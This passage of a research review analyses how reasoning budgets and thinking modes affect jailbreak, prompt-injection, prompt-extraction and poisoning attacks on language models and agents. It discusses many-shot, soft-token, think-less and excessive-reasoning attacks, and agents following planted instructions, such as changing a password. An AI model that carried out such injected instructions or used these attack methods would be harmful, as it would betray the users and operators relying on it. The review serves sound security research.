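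The 20% also has no baseline, because the attacks were not run a second time on V3. Some may have succeeded only because the search gave V3 many chances to make an ordinary mistake. If V3 had a 2% chance of error on each attempt regardless of the added text, 20 attempts would produce at least one error on 33% of the problems, close to the 35% on which the search succeeded. V3's real error rate may have been lower, but without a second run, we can't tell how many of the 574 attacks would have worked again on V3.

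Rajeev and colleagues also tested three pieces of text that could be added to any problem, this time comparing the results with R1's ordinary errors. On 225 problems, they report a combined error rate of 4.5% for R1, three times its usual 1.5%. The combined rate counts a problem as an error if any of the three texts led to a wrong answer, so R1 had three chances to fail. If 1.5% is R1's error rate on a single run, three runs without any added text would include at least one error 4.4% of the time. The separate results for each text avoid this problem. One text made no difference, and the other two multiplied errors by 1.7 and 2.0. Even a doubling means only about seven wrong answers in 225 instead of three or four.

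In a later study, *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreaks found on a stand-in model. Their search method needs access to a model's weights, which an outside attacker doesn't have for a closed model. They ran the search on an open model and tried the resulting attacks on Qwen3-8B, which they treated as closed. The attacks succeeded 15% of the time. Searching directly on the smaller Qwen3-4B succeeded 36% of the time, but using a stand-in achieved about five times as much success per unit of computation. An attacker may therefore prefer a stand-in even when most of its attacks fail to transfer.

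The stand-in is an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 in the paper's text but a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in the caption to its results, so it is unclear how much compute it needed. The experiment also provides little evidence about long reasoning, since responses averaged only 180 to 320 tokens.

### When the model changes too

R1 differs from V3 in its training as well as in how long it reasons, so the 20% transfer rate reflects both differences. Rajeev and colleagues also replayed V3's attacks on a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's outputs, and 50% succeeded. Like R1, that model reasons before answering, so the higher rate suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal.

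Transfer between two models can also depend on the direction. In Jain and colleagues' replays, attacks found on GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks found on Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A stand-in that is easy to attack may therefore produce many attacks that fail against the real target. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier competition, similarly reports that attacks generally worked best on the model they were designed for, and that those found on OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, transferred unusually well.

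*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) finds that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer if it works strongly on the original model and if the two models represent text similarly internally. Training a stand-in model on the target's answers to harmless prompts made jailbreaks found on the stand-in transfer better. A single model has the same weights at two reasoning levels, so these findings suggest that attacks should usually transfer better between levels than between a stand-in and its target. Low transfer from V3 to R1 is therefore weak evidence that an attack found on R1 with little reasoning would fail when R1 reasons for longer.

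Dziemian and colleagues came closer to testing reasoning alone. They replayed 2,449 attacks on two versions of Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The attacks succeeded 35% of the time on the non-thinking version and 30% on the thinking version. The competition had used the thinking version, so some of the attacks were found on that model, which probably raised its success rate. But Moonshot released the two versions as separate models with different training, so the five-point gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

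A tester who has to use a stand-in can separate the effect of changing models from the effect of longer reasoning by replaying the same attacks on the stand-in, on the target with minimal reasoning, and on the target with full reasoning. Suppose the success rates are 60%, 30% and 20%. Changing models halved the success rate, and the extra reasoning then cut it by a third. Without the second test, the tester might attribute the whole two-thirds drop to reasoning.

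## Fixed attacks run at rising reasoning budgets

The human replay test produced only 80 results at each reasoning level, too few to show how an attack's success changes as a model reasons longer. Zaremba and colleagues ran most of their other attacks automatically, against OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, and varied only how much reasoning they requested. They did not train the models to resist these attacks or tell them what an attack would look like.

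| Attack | Fixed or adaptive | Target | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot examples | Fixed | Arithmetic | Success falls towards zero |
| Optimised soft tokens | Adaptive | Arithmetic | Success falls on nearly every task, but strong versions still work |
| Automated attacker | Adaptive | Arithmetic | Success falls |
| Automated attacker | Adaptive | Misuse prompts | Little or no change |
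| Instructions planted in a web page | Fixed | Factual questions | Success falls to zero in most settings |
| StrongREJECT jailbreaks | Fixed | Forbidden requests | Answers become safer at almost every step |
| Altered photographs | Fixed | Image classification | Success falls slightly |

### Rules that are easy to check

Many of the tests used arithmetic because it shows clearly whether an attack has worked. The model received a mathematics problem and a marked passage that it had to ignore. The attacker controlled only that passage and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer, or multiply it by seven.

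The many-shot attack fills the passage with examples in which the attacker's answer appears correct. Adding examples made the attack stronger, but with the number held constant, its success fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. One published sample of reasoning includes the option of copying the examples, then a reminder to ignore them, and then a correct calculation of the product.

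Soft tokens are a much more powerful attack. A language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and the attacker optimises these vectors directly instead of choosing words. This requires access to the model's weights, so ordinary users of a commercial model cannot do it. Zaremba and colleagues optimised the vectors on one set of problems and tested them on another. With no limit on the vectors' size, adding more of them soon brought the success rate close to 100%. When they kept the vectors to the size of ordinary ones, extra reasoning helped the models resist, but attacks with enough vectors still worked well at the highest levels of reasoning tested. The models were most vulnerable when the problem was hard and the attacker's answer was easy to produce.

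The automated attacker is another language model. It proposes an attack, receives a description of the target's response and tries again, up to 25 times. It also succeeded less often in the arithmetic tests when the target reasoned for longer, but the plots may exaggerate the trend. They show the target's total computation per run, and a run ends at the first success. If the total includes every attempt, runs that succeed early automatically appear at the low-compute end. The many-shot results don't have this problem, because each comes from a single answer.

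In the web test, the model answered a factual question using a page that contained the correct answer. Zaremba and colleagues planted from one to many instructions in the page, telling the model to output a particular word instead. The word was unrelated to the question, so reasoning about the instruction would give the model little reason to follow it. A real attacker would probably choose something less conspicuous.

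StrongREJECT is a public benchmark of forbidden requests and jailbreaks. Zaremba and colleagues combined 35 jailbreaks from social media and research papers with 60 requests that break OpenAI's policies. For each request, they averaged the scores of the worst 10% of answers, as if the attacker already knew which jailbreaks would work best. This measure is demanding because choosing the worst answers afterwards also selects lucky successes.

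### Stating a rule and complying with it

The automated attacker did much better on misuse prompts, which are StrongREJECT's forbidden requests without its jailbreaks. It could reword a request in any way, as long as the answer would still be relevant to the original request. It succeeded within a few attempts at every reasoning level.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to loopholes in the rules. Early on, the attacker usually removed any sign of harmful intent, which can turn a forbidden request into a question the model is allowed to answer. The grader still compared the answer with the original request, so it could count an attack as successful even when the model had broken no rule.

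They compare the problem to a legal system, in which lawmakers write the law and judges apply it. Extra reasoning can help the model apply its rules, but it cannot fill gaps in them. For a model to behave safely, someone must have written adequate rules, and the model must tell instructions apart from other text, know the rules, and apply them to the case in front of it. The experiments show that reasoning helps with the last of these conditions, but they do not address the others.

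A simpler rewording gave a similar result. The many-shot attack worked less than 5% of the time on the original misuse prompts and up to 25% of the time after a small grammatical change, and extra reasoning did not appear to help. The researchers read the answers and found many hard to classify.

The loophole explanation is plausible, but the paper supports it with examples rather than a count of how many successes were harmless. Some may have been real failures that extra reasoning did not prevent. The distinction matters less to an operator if a permitted answer still helps someone do harm.

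Reasoning can greatly help a model respond safely when it has to work out that a request is harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested OpenAI's open gpt-oss models on harmful aims whose parts were scattered through a text. Across different text lengths, the share of safe responses rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. Going from medium to high more than doubled the length of the reasoning but brought a smaller gain than going from low to medium. For the larger model, the improvement was greatest when the harmful aim was hardest to piece together.

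At medium reasoning effort, with a 16,000-token text, the smaller gpt-oss model missed the harm in 21.7% of cases. In another 17.7%, it recognised the harm and gave a warning but complied anyway. Higher effort made it miss the harm less often.

### Open models from 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens

Wu and colleagues ran similar tests on 12 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using budget forcing to set reasoning length. All their attacks were fixed and came from public benchmarks. The table gives approximate results for the paper's example models.

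| Test | Number of inputs | Model | Attacks resisted at 100 tokens | Attacks resisted at 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 500 | QwQ-32B | 35% | 75% |
| Prompt extraction | 570 | QwQ-32B | 60% | 80% |
| Harmful requests | 450 | Qwen3-8B | 70% | 70% |

In a prompt extraction attack, the attacker tries to make a model reveal secret information in its instructions, such as a password. Wu and colleagues tested this attack, which Zaremba and colleagues had not, and found that longer reasoning helped most of the 12 models resist it.

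For QwQ-32B, the injections' success rate fell from 65% to 25% as the reasoning budget grew 160-fold. On the Elo scale used for the Go results, QwQ-32B gained about 41 points per doubling of the budget, similar to the 30 to 70 points that Go programs gained against the most durable ring attacks. The comparison is loose because a benchmark mixes weak and strong attacks, while each Go adversary is a single attack. QwQ-32B may also have improved more than most of the other models.

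The injections were mild. Each was a harmless question hidden in a document, and the prompt included a rule to ignore any instructions there. If a model is cut off at 100 tokens, its reasoning may not yet have reached that rule, so some of the improvement may come from letting it finish its normal reasoning.

Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning did not help with harmful requests because such requests are often ambiguous. But they also wrote explicit rules into the injection and extraction prompts and added none to the harmful requests, where the models had to rely on their training. Adding a written policy to the harmful requests would show whether ambiguity or the missing rules made the difference.

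### Success that rises before it falls

More reasoning sometimes strengthened an attack before weakening it. When the many-shot attack was used to make o1-mini multiply its answer by seven, it failed at very low compute, succeeded more often as the model reasoned for longer, and then its success rate fell towards zero. Zaremba and colleagues think the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's pattern, because it had to solve the problem correctly before it could multiply the answer by seven.

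*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a similar threshold for jailbreaks that require a model to decode or follow a transformed instruction. A weak model responds harmlessly because it does not understand the request, while a stronger one understands it and may comply. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that attacks on GPT-5-mini succeeded more often at low effort than at either minimal or high effort. A search at the lowest setting can therefore miss attacks that work at a somewhat higher one.

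Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, found a related effect with a different kind of inference compute, the number of layers that process each token. An operator can save computation by taking the model's answer from an intermediate layer. Najmuldeen and Mousavi used an adaptive attack, optimising a new jailbreak at each depth for 50 harmful requests from each of two benchmarks.

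Against Llama 3 8B, the attack succeeded 28% of the time on both benchmarks when the model used all 32 layers, but only 4% and 2% when it stopped after layer 15. The difference was much smaller for Llama 2 7B, where success rose from 36% to 44% on one benchmark and from 46% to 54% on the other. Each rise amounts to only four requests, so chance could explain it.

Lower ability probably explains part of the protection at layer 15, where Llama 3 answered 31% of questions correctly on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test where guessing scores 25%. But at layer 21 it matched the full model on that test, and the attack still succeeded only 12% of the time. The full model did better on other tests, so the two were not equally capable. The attack also ran for only 150 optimisation steps at each depth, and a longer search might have found more jailbreaks at the shallower exits.

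Attack success can also fall and then recover. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) studied models trained on data that an attacker had poisoned. One implanted behaviour, inserting advertisements, appeared about 80% of the time however long the model reasoned. The success rate of another, which made the model misuse a concept, fell by 12% as the reasoning budget rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, then recovered at 4,096 tokens and above.

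### Why reasoning helped less with images

Zaremba and colleagues also tested o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts images, on a set of 200 photographs called Attack-Bard. Other researchers had altered these photographs slightly to fool Google's Bard, and nobody had adapted the alterations to o1-v. The model's failure rate fell only from 46% to 39% as its reasoning increased. Longer reasoning also made it more accurate on the unaltered photographs, so this gain may partly reflect better image classification in general.

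In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, which holds that extra inference compute protects a model more when the components of an attacked input resemble its training data. A model can follow a rule such as "ignore small distortions" only if it can first make sense of the distorted image. If it mistakes a bird for something else, longer reasoning starts from the wrong description.

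In one illustration of this, several image models described altered photographs in words, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified the descriptions. One model with no special protection described a water bird as a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" at both low and high reasoning effort. Given the best-protected model's description of the same photograph, Claude chose the wrong bird at low effort and the right one at high effort. Over the whole set, extra reasoning made no difference when the descriptions came from the unprotected model.

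The usual protection is adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked examples. McDonald and colleagues compared five models with different amounts of this training. Each model classified the photographs twice, once answering immediately and once writing out its reasoning first, in a response of up to 500 tokens.

| Model | Adversarial training | Gain on clean images (percentage points) | Accuracy on attacked images, immediate answer | Accuracy on attacked images, with reasoning |
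|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 12.5 | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 9.5 | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 10.5 | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 5.0 | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 10.5 | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The first three models chose from 30 labels and the last two from 1,000, so accuracies are not directly comparable between the two groups. Reasoning helped the two protected models about as much on attacked images as on clean ones. The unprotected models lost roughly half or more of the benefit when the images were attacked.

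McDonald and colleagues report a statistically significant gain on attacked images only for the protected models, but they used a strict threshold of p < 0.01. The gains for the unprotected LLaVA-v1.5 and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B would have been significant at the more common threshold of 0.05. The results therefore suggest that protection increases the benefit of reasoning, not that unprotected models don't benefit.

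A test on a single reasoning model is more convincing. McDonald and colleagues took InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B and adversarially trained its vision encoder, the part that turns an image into vectors for the language model. They compared the original and hardened versions using budget forcing, repeating each evaluation 30 times. With thousands of reasoning tokens, the original improved little on attacked images, but the hardened version became significantly more accurate.

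Versions trained against smaller distortions did better on attacked images with just one reasoning token, but some gained little from further reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already achieved most of the possible improvement. Those versions also lost accuracy on clean images.

They also ran an adaptive attack that used the LLaVA models' weights to adjust an image step by step until the model gave the attacker's answer. As a crude way to increase compute, they repeated a security instruction in the prompt. When large distortions were allowed, adding five copies of the instruction raised the average number of steps the attack needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for the unprotected model, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the best-protected one.

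About two-thirds of the best-protected model's gain came from the first copy, which took it to 50.8 steps. That copy added a rule as well as computation, so the increase from one copy to five better tests the effect of computation alone. That increase was only 12.4 steps, and the averages had standard errors of 8 to 10 steps, so it could be due to chance.

The hypothesis also fits the Go results. Tseng and colleagues trained a program against ring attacks, and search then greatly helped it beat a familiar adversary. KataGo, before it had any such training, still lost its hardest games even with a billion visits.

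### Frontier models at several effort levels

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) report the closest measurement of transfer across reasoning levels in *Climbing the Hill*. They trained a small open model to write prompt injections, first against weaker OpenAI models and finally against GPT-5.6-Terra at medium effort. They then froze the attacker and ran it against GPT-5.6-Terra at three effort levels, with ten injections for each of 560 test cases.

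| Effort | Success rate per attempt | Cases with at least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

The 18.3% success rate at medium effort provides the same-level baseline that the human replay test lacked. At high effort, the attacker's success rate was 96% of that baseline. On tasks involving GitHub, it rose slightly, from 29.2% at medium effort to 31.4% at high effort.

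Changing the model had a far larger effect. The same frozen attacker succeeded on 69.6% of attempts against GPT-5.6-Luna, a less robust model in the same family, and on 2.9% against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust.

These results differ greatly from the web test on o1, where injections stopped working in most settings. The type of injection may explain part of the difference. The trained attacker learned to make its instructions look like part of the user's task, so the model could not reject them just for being irrelevant. The results also list effort levels rather than tokens used, so it is unclear how much more GPT-5.6-Terra reasoned at high effort.

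Tests on gpt-oss also show that the type of attack matters. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) ran three jailbreak methods that exploit the way these models reason about safety, each at low, medium and high effort. Two succeeded more than 85% of the time at every level, and the success rate of the third, weaker method also changed little. Higher effort had greatly improved gpt-oss models' responses to harmful aims scattered through a text, where extra reasoning helped them find the hidden harm.

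Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) compares three models with and without extended thinking, the company's name for a longer reasoning stage. The tests used adaptive prompt injections, so the results do not measure transfer. The table gives the success rate per attempt without additional safeguards, first without extended thinking and then with it.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Web browsing |
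|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.6% → 18.3% | 19.0% → 41.8% | 16.2% → 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.7% → 0.3% | 35.4% → 28.0% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 20.0% → 17.8% | 0.5% → 0.3% |

Extended thinking reduced the attacker's success in five of the nine comparisons and increased it in three. For Sonnet 4.5, it cut the success rate by about two-fifths in coding but more than doubled it in computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface. A test in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how reasoning affects attacks in another, even for the same model.

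Extended thinking also helped little against a persistent attacker in computer use. With 200 attempts per goal, the attacker succeeded at least once on 85.7% of goals against either Opus model without extended thinking and on 78.6% with it. These percentages match 12 and 11 successes out of 14, so the difference may be a single goal.

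## Cases where longer reasoning helps the attacker

Extended thinking made computer-use injections against Claude Sonnet 4.5 more successful, so a tester who tried them only without it would have underestimated the danger. Tests at low inference compute can therefore miss weaknesses as well as exaggerate them. They can miss weaknesses when the attacker can read the reasoning, when an attack changes how long the model reasons, or when thinking makes the model better at carrying out the attacker's instructions.

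### When the attacker can read the reasoning

Wu and colleagues found gains from longer reasoning when they judged only the final answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually hide their models' reasoning, but anyone who runs an open model can read its reasoning. Wu and colleagues therefore also searched the reasoning itself for "malicious" tokens, such as a secret password or forbidden instructions.

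Every extra token is another chance for one to appear. If each token has at least a probability p of being malicious, whatever came before it, the chance that at least one appears in L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is one in 10,000, the chance of a leak is at least 1% over 100 tokens, 9.5% over 1,000 and 80% over 16,000. The bound is only useful if p isn't negligible. If p is one in a billion, the minimum risk over 16,000 tokens is less than 0.002%.

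In the experiments, R1-Qwen-14B, an open model from the DeepSeek R1 series, resisted about 90% of prompt injections at 100 reasoning tokens but less than 20% at 16,000. Any malicious token in the reasoning counted as a failure. The model's resistance to prompt extraction fell by roughly 60%. Across the models tested, resistance to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

A drop was expected, because budget forcing makes a long chain by extending a shorter one, so the long chain contains every leak in the short one. Only the size of the drop is informative, and it suggests that the risk varies from prompt to prompt. If every token had carried the same risk, a 10% failure rate at 100 tokens would have meant a failure rate of almost exactly 100% at 16,000.

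Wu and colleagues point out that a malicious token in the reasoning does not always cause harm. An attacker who plants an instruction in a document usually wants to control the model's final output, so it matters little if the reasoning mentions the instruction. But an attacker who wants a password has it as soon as it appears in the reasoning. With harmful requests, the reasoning may contain dangerous details that the final answer leaves out. R1-Qwen-14B's largest reported drop came from the test with planted instructions, where a malicious token in the reasoning matters least.

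Hiding the reasoning removes only part of the risk. Some models can use tools while they reason, so an injected instruction may take effect before the model gives its final answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call outside services while reasoning. One model, Phi-4-reason, avoided every unsafe call with 100 tokens of reasoning but only about 87% with 8,000. These models were not built to use tools, so the result may not carry over to models that were.

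Attackers can also get a model to reveal reasoning that its provider meant to hide. In a public competition that Wu and colleagues describe, participants did this at least ten times with each of o1-preview and o1-mini, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

### Attacks on the length of reasoning

Many deployed models adjust how long they reason based on the prompt, so an attacker can influence the length of their reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues combined a "Think Less" attack, which makes a model reason less, with a many-shot attack strong enough to beat the models at low compute. The combination worked much better than the many-shot attack alone against o1-mini, whose reasoning became considerably shorter. It was less successful against o1-preview.

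An attack that works only at low compute can therefore still threaten a model that normally reasons for longer. Suppose an attack succeeds 60% of the time after 200 reasoning tokens and 5% of the time after 5,000, and the deployed model usually uses 5,000. If the attacker can also get the model to stop after 200, the success rate may rise to 60% without any change in the operator's settings. A tester who considered only the model's usual reasoning length might miss this risk.

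Operators can watch for attacks that cut the reasoning short, because an unusually short chain of reasoning is easy to flag. Zaremba and colleagues also checked whether their other attacks had worked this way. In most cases the amount of reasoning hardly changed, and in some it increased.

Zaremba and colleagues compared runs at the same requested level of compute. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of runs with the most reasoning than in runs of median length. The longest runs often seemed stuck in unproductive loops, which the researchers call "nerd sniping" and warn that attackers could cause deliberately. Their automated attacker sometimes found a version of this, distracting the model with other work.

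More reasoning still helped on average in these tests, unlike in lookahead pathology, where the average decision gets worse. The comparison also doesn't show that long reasoning caused the failures, since a hard problem or a strong attack could lead to both long reasoning and failure. Yang (2026) similarly found in *The Cost of Thinking* that harmful answers tended to follow longer reasoning, but those answers came from many different prompts.

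*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a better-controlled comparison by running an agent several times from the same point. It pairs runs in which Qwen3-8B followed an injected instruction with runs from the same point in which it did not. The run that followed the instruction had the longer reasoning in 63% of pairs. This still doesn't establish that longer reasoning caused the agent to follow the instruction, because an agent that has decided to do an extra task may need more words to plan it.

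The content of the extra reasoning need not be harmful: *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* found that long stretches of benign reasoning can weaken a model's refusals.

Other attacks aim only to waste computation. Si, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, created inputs that made two open models reason three to nine times as long. On one set of 50 mathematics problems, the Llama-based model's average rose from 574 to 1,914 reasoning tokens, and the model used 2.7 times as much energy. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so an operator who monitored only answer quality would not notice the attack. The inputs also lengthened the reasoning of commercial models, including o3-mini. A tester who capped reasoning at a few hundred tokens would largely miss this weakness, because the cap would keep the model from reasoning much longer than usual.

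### Thinking switched off and on

Many researchers compare models with and without a thinking stage instead of varying the length of that stage. Their results disagree, partly because some of the comparisons are between two different models.

*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) tested 35 attacks on three pairs of models, each with one reasoning model and one that answered directly. The attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the others, so the reasoning models were slightly less vulnerable to these attacks overall.

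The gap was much larger for some types of attack, and it went in both directions:

| Type of attack | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Automated jailbreak search | 31% | 63% |
| Adversarial text added to the prompt | 8% | 30% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 38% | 42% |
| Terminal control codes | 49% | 53% |
| General prompt injection | 67% | 58% |
| Requests for malware | 84% | 66% |
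| Malicious web code | 33% | 4% |

The overall average therefore depends on how many attacks of each type the researchers included. Weighting the seven types equally reverses the result, giving 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the others.

The models in each pair also differed in ways other than reasoning. One pair consisted of a reasoning model and a model specialised for coding. Another consisted of a 49-billion-parameter reasoning model from Nvidia and a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. The automated jailbreak search succeeded 81.5% of the time against DeepSeek R1 and 3.7% against DeepSeek V3, but it succeeded less often against Nvidia's model than against Meta's. Differences in safety training could explain much of this variation.

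Yang found that thinking helped the attacker more consistently. The study covered nine models, four jailbreak methods and two sets of harmful requests, which gives 72 comparisons. Attacks succeeded more often with thinking in 64 of them, less often in four and equally often in four.

Three of the nine cases, including those with the largest gaps, compared different models. The other six each compared one model with thinking on and off, and thinking made attacks more successful in 41 of their 48 comparisons. These comparisons may not all be independent, because the results of one jailbreak method on the four open Qwen3 models are almost identical for both sets of requests.

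Yang's explanation is that models often recognise that a request is harmful and answer anyway. About 80% of the harmful responses contained phrases that Yang associates with refusal. But those phrases include "never" and "is not", which appear in many long texts for other reasons, so this is weak evidence that the models recognised the harm.

Thinking can also help an agent complete an attacker's task. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of prompt injection on Qwen-Flash in four simulated settings, including banking and travel. Switching thinking on increased the success rate in 14 of the 16 combinations of attack and setting, and the average rose from 52% to 70%. In the other two, the attack already succeeded at least 90% of the time without thinking. Deng and colleagues conclude that thinking made the model better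 at carrying out complex injected goals but not at detecting them.

Testing the same model with thinking on and off avoids the problem of mismatched pairs. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, gave plain harmful requests to four sizes of Qwen3. Thinking raised the share of unsafe answers at every size. At 1.7 billion parameters, for example, the share rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. The increase was statistically significant at the three smaller sizes and narrowly missed significance at 8 billion.

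*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports increases for the 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions on 2,000 harmful queries from a public jailbreak collection. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that thinking lowered safety scores for Qwen3-8B and Pangu, another open model. In *SafeRBench* (2025), thinking made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier but the mid-sized ones safer.

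Several of these studies, and Jia and colleagues' work on agents, tested Qwen3-8B, so their results can be set side by side:

| Source | Test | Failure rate, thinking off | Failure rate, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latif and colleagues | Plain harmful requests | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | Queries from a jailbreak collection | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Yang | Most successful of four jailbreaks, first set of requests | 22.9% | 40.2% |
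| *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* | Safety score, subtracted from 100% | 24.4% | 48.0% |
| Jia and colleagues | Prompt injections against an agent | 42% | 32% |

So the same model became somewhat worse at refusing harmful requests but better at resisting injections. Wu and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they varied the reasoning budget.

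### Why switches and budgets can disagree

For harmful requests, however, tests that vary the reasoning budget don't fully agree with tests that switch thinking on or off. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's refusal rate barely changed with the budget, whereas the on/off tests mostly found the model less safe with thinking on. Latif and colleagues' on/off tests even used one of the same benchmarks as Wu and colleagues.

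One possible reason is that switching thinking on changes more than the amount of computation. A developer may train a model on different examples for its two modes, so switching can bring out different learned behaviour. A model with a budget of 100 tokens is already in thinking mode, so if most of the harm comes from entering that mode, a test that only varies the budget will not detect it.

The two tests also cover different parts of the curve. Suppose an attack succeeds 20% of the time with thinking off, 45% with a short budget and 30% with a long one. An on/off test at the long budget would suggest that reasoning helps the attacker, while one that compared the short and long budgets would suggest that it helps the defender. Both measurements would be correct. Real attacks' success rates can also change direction as the budget grows, as they did for one many-shot attack on o1-mini and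 one behaviour in *Thought-Transfer*.

The measured effect of thinking also depends on whether the judge evaluates the model's reasoning or only its answer. Latif and colleagues evaluated the two separately. When they counted unsafe content in either one, thinking raised the unsafe rate by 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points, compared with 1.7 to 9.2 points when they counted only answers. A model with thinking off has no reasoning to judge, so the broader measure gives it fewer chances to fail than a model with thinking on. Yang's instructions to the AI judges include an example in which the model's reasoning is part of the answer, so some of the attacks counted as successes in that study may also have produced harmful reasoning followed by a safer answer.

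Another possible complication is that developers often recommend different sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses its words, with thinking on and off. Jia and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on banking tasks. Changing only the sampling settings lowered the attack success rate from 60% to 59%. Turning thinking on with the settings held constant lowered it to 38%, so sampling explains almost none of the effect in that case.

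### When an agent decides to follow an injection

Jia and colleagues also measured when an agent's response to an injection becomes settled. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent encounters planted instructions while working with simulated services such as email and banking. They replayed each task up to the moment when the agent first read the injection, then let it continue several times, usually eight times without thinking and four times with it.

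If every continuation from a given point ends the same way, the outcome was settled when the agent read the injection. If some follow the injection and others don't, something later made the difference. Let p(s) be the probability that the agent follows the injection from starting point s, and let y be the average of p(s) over all starting points. The share of the variation in outcomes that was settled at the moment of reading is

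V = Var[p(s)] / (y · (1 − y))

V is 1 if the agent always follows the injection from some starting points and never from the others, and 0 if it is equally likely to follow the injection from every starting point.

For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 without thinking and 0.62 with it. The share of starting points with mixed outcomes rose from 7% without thinking to 28% with it. So without thinking, the outcome was almost always settled as soon as the agent read the injection. Thinking made the outcome depend much more on what the agent wrote next.

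To see how the decision developed, Jia and colleagues cut the reasoning off partway and sampled new continuations from that point. On banking tasks with mixed outcomes, the first 30% of the reasoning resolved 36% of the remaining uncertainty about the outcome. This rose to 55% halfway through and 62% after 70%. The agent therefore reached its decision partly through its reasoning, rather than only justifying the decision afterwards.

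Noticing the injection did not determine whether the agent followed it. Most runs that followed the injection mentioned it early in the reasoning, but so did nearly half of those that resisted. In one case, the injection told the agent to change an account password. The first half of the agent's reasoning never mentioned a password, but the agent changed it in that run and in all four continuations from the halfway point.

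A decision that remains open for longer can go either way, and the effect on attack success differed greatly between models:

| Model | Tasks | Success rate, thinking off | Success rate, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All four groups | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | Banking | 94% | 69% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Banking and Slack | 13% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Banking and Slack | 62% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Banking | 6% | 51% |

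Nemotron is the clearest example of a weakness that a low-compute test would miss. It followed about one injection in 17 with thinking off, but about half with thinking on. For the Qwen3 models, testing with thinking off would have overestimated the danger.

The effect of thinking also depended on the type of injection. On Qwen3-8B's banking tasks, thinking reduced V by 0.25 when the injection posed as a message from the user, but by only 0.06 when it openly told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. The agent reasoned for about the same length in both cases, so the amount of reasoning alone can't explain the difference. Jia and colleagues suggest that the agent has two plausible requests to weigh when the injection looks like a message from the user, but little to consider when it is an open override. They did not test this explanation directly.

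Even when thinking lowers the overall success rate, it can change which attacks work. Across starting points, Qwen3-8B's probabilities of following the injection with and without thinking had a correlation of only 0.61, compared with 0.98 when only the sampling settings changed. Some of the difference may be noise, because each probability is a rough estimate from four continuations. Still, the attacks that succeed with thinking off may be a poor guide to those that succeed with thinking on.

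Outcomes that stay undecided for longer are also harder to measure. For most of the models, two runs from the same starting point gave the same result 90% to 99% of the time without thinking, but 65% to 94% with it. On three of the four groups of tasks, Qwen3-8B with thinking needed 3 to 11 runs per task before a majority vote had a 90% chance of identifying the more likely outcome. In the travel tasks, thinking lowered the success rate by 4.6 percentage points, but 14% of single-run comparisons would have shown an increase.

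The starting points all came from tasks that Qwen3-8B had begun without thinking. An agent that thinks from the beginning might read different material or reach the injection by another route, and the other models had to continue work that Qwen3-8B had started. The experiment therefore isolates how each agent responds once it has read an injection, but success rates for complete tasks could differ.

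## Evidence from competitions and deployed models

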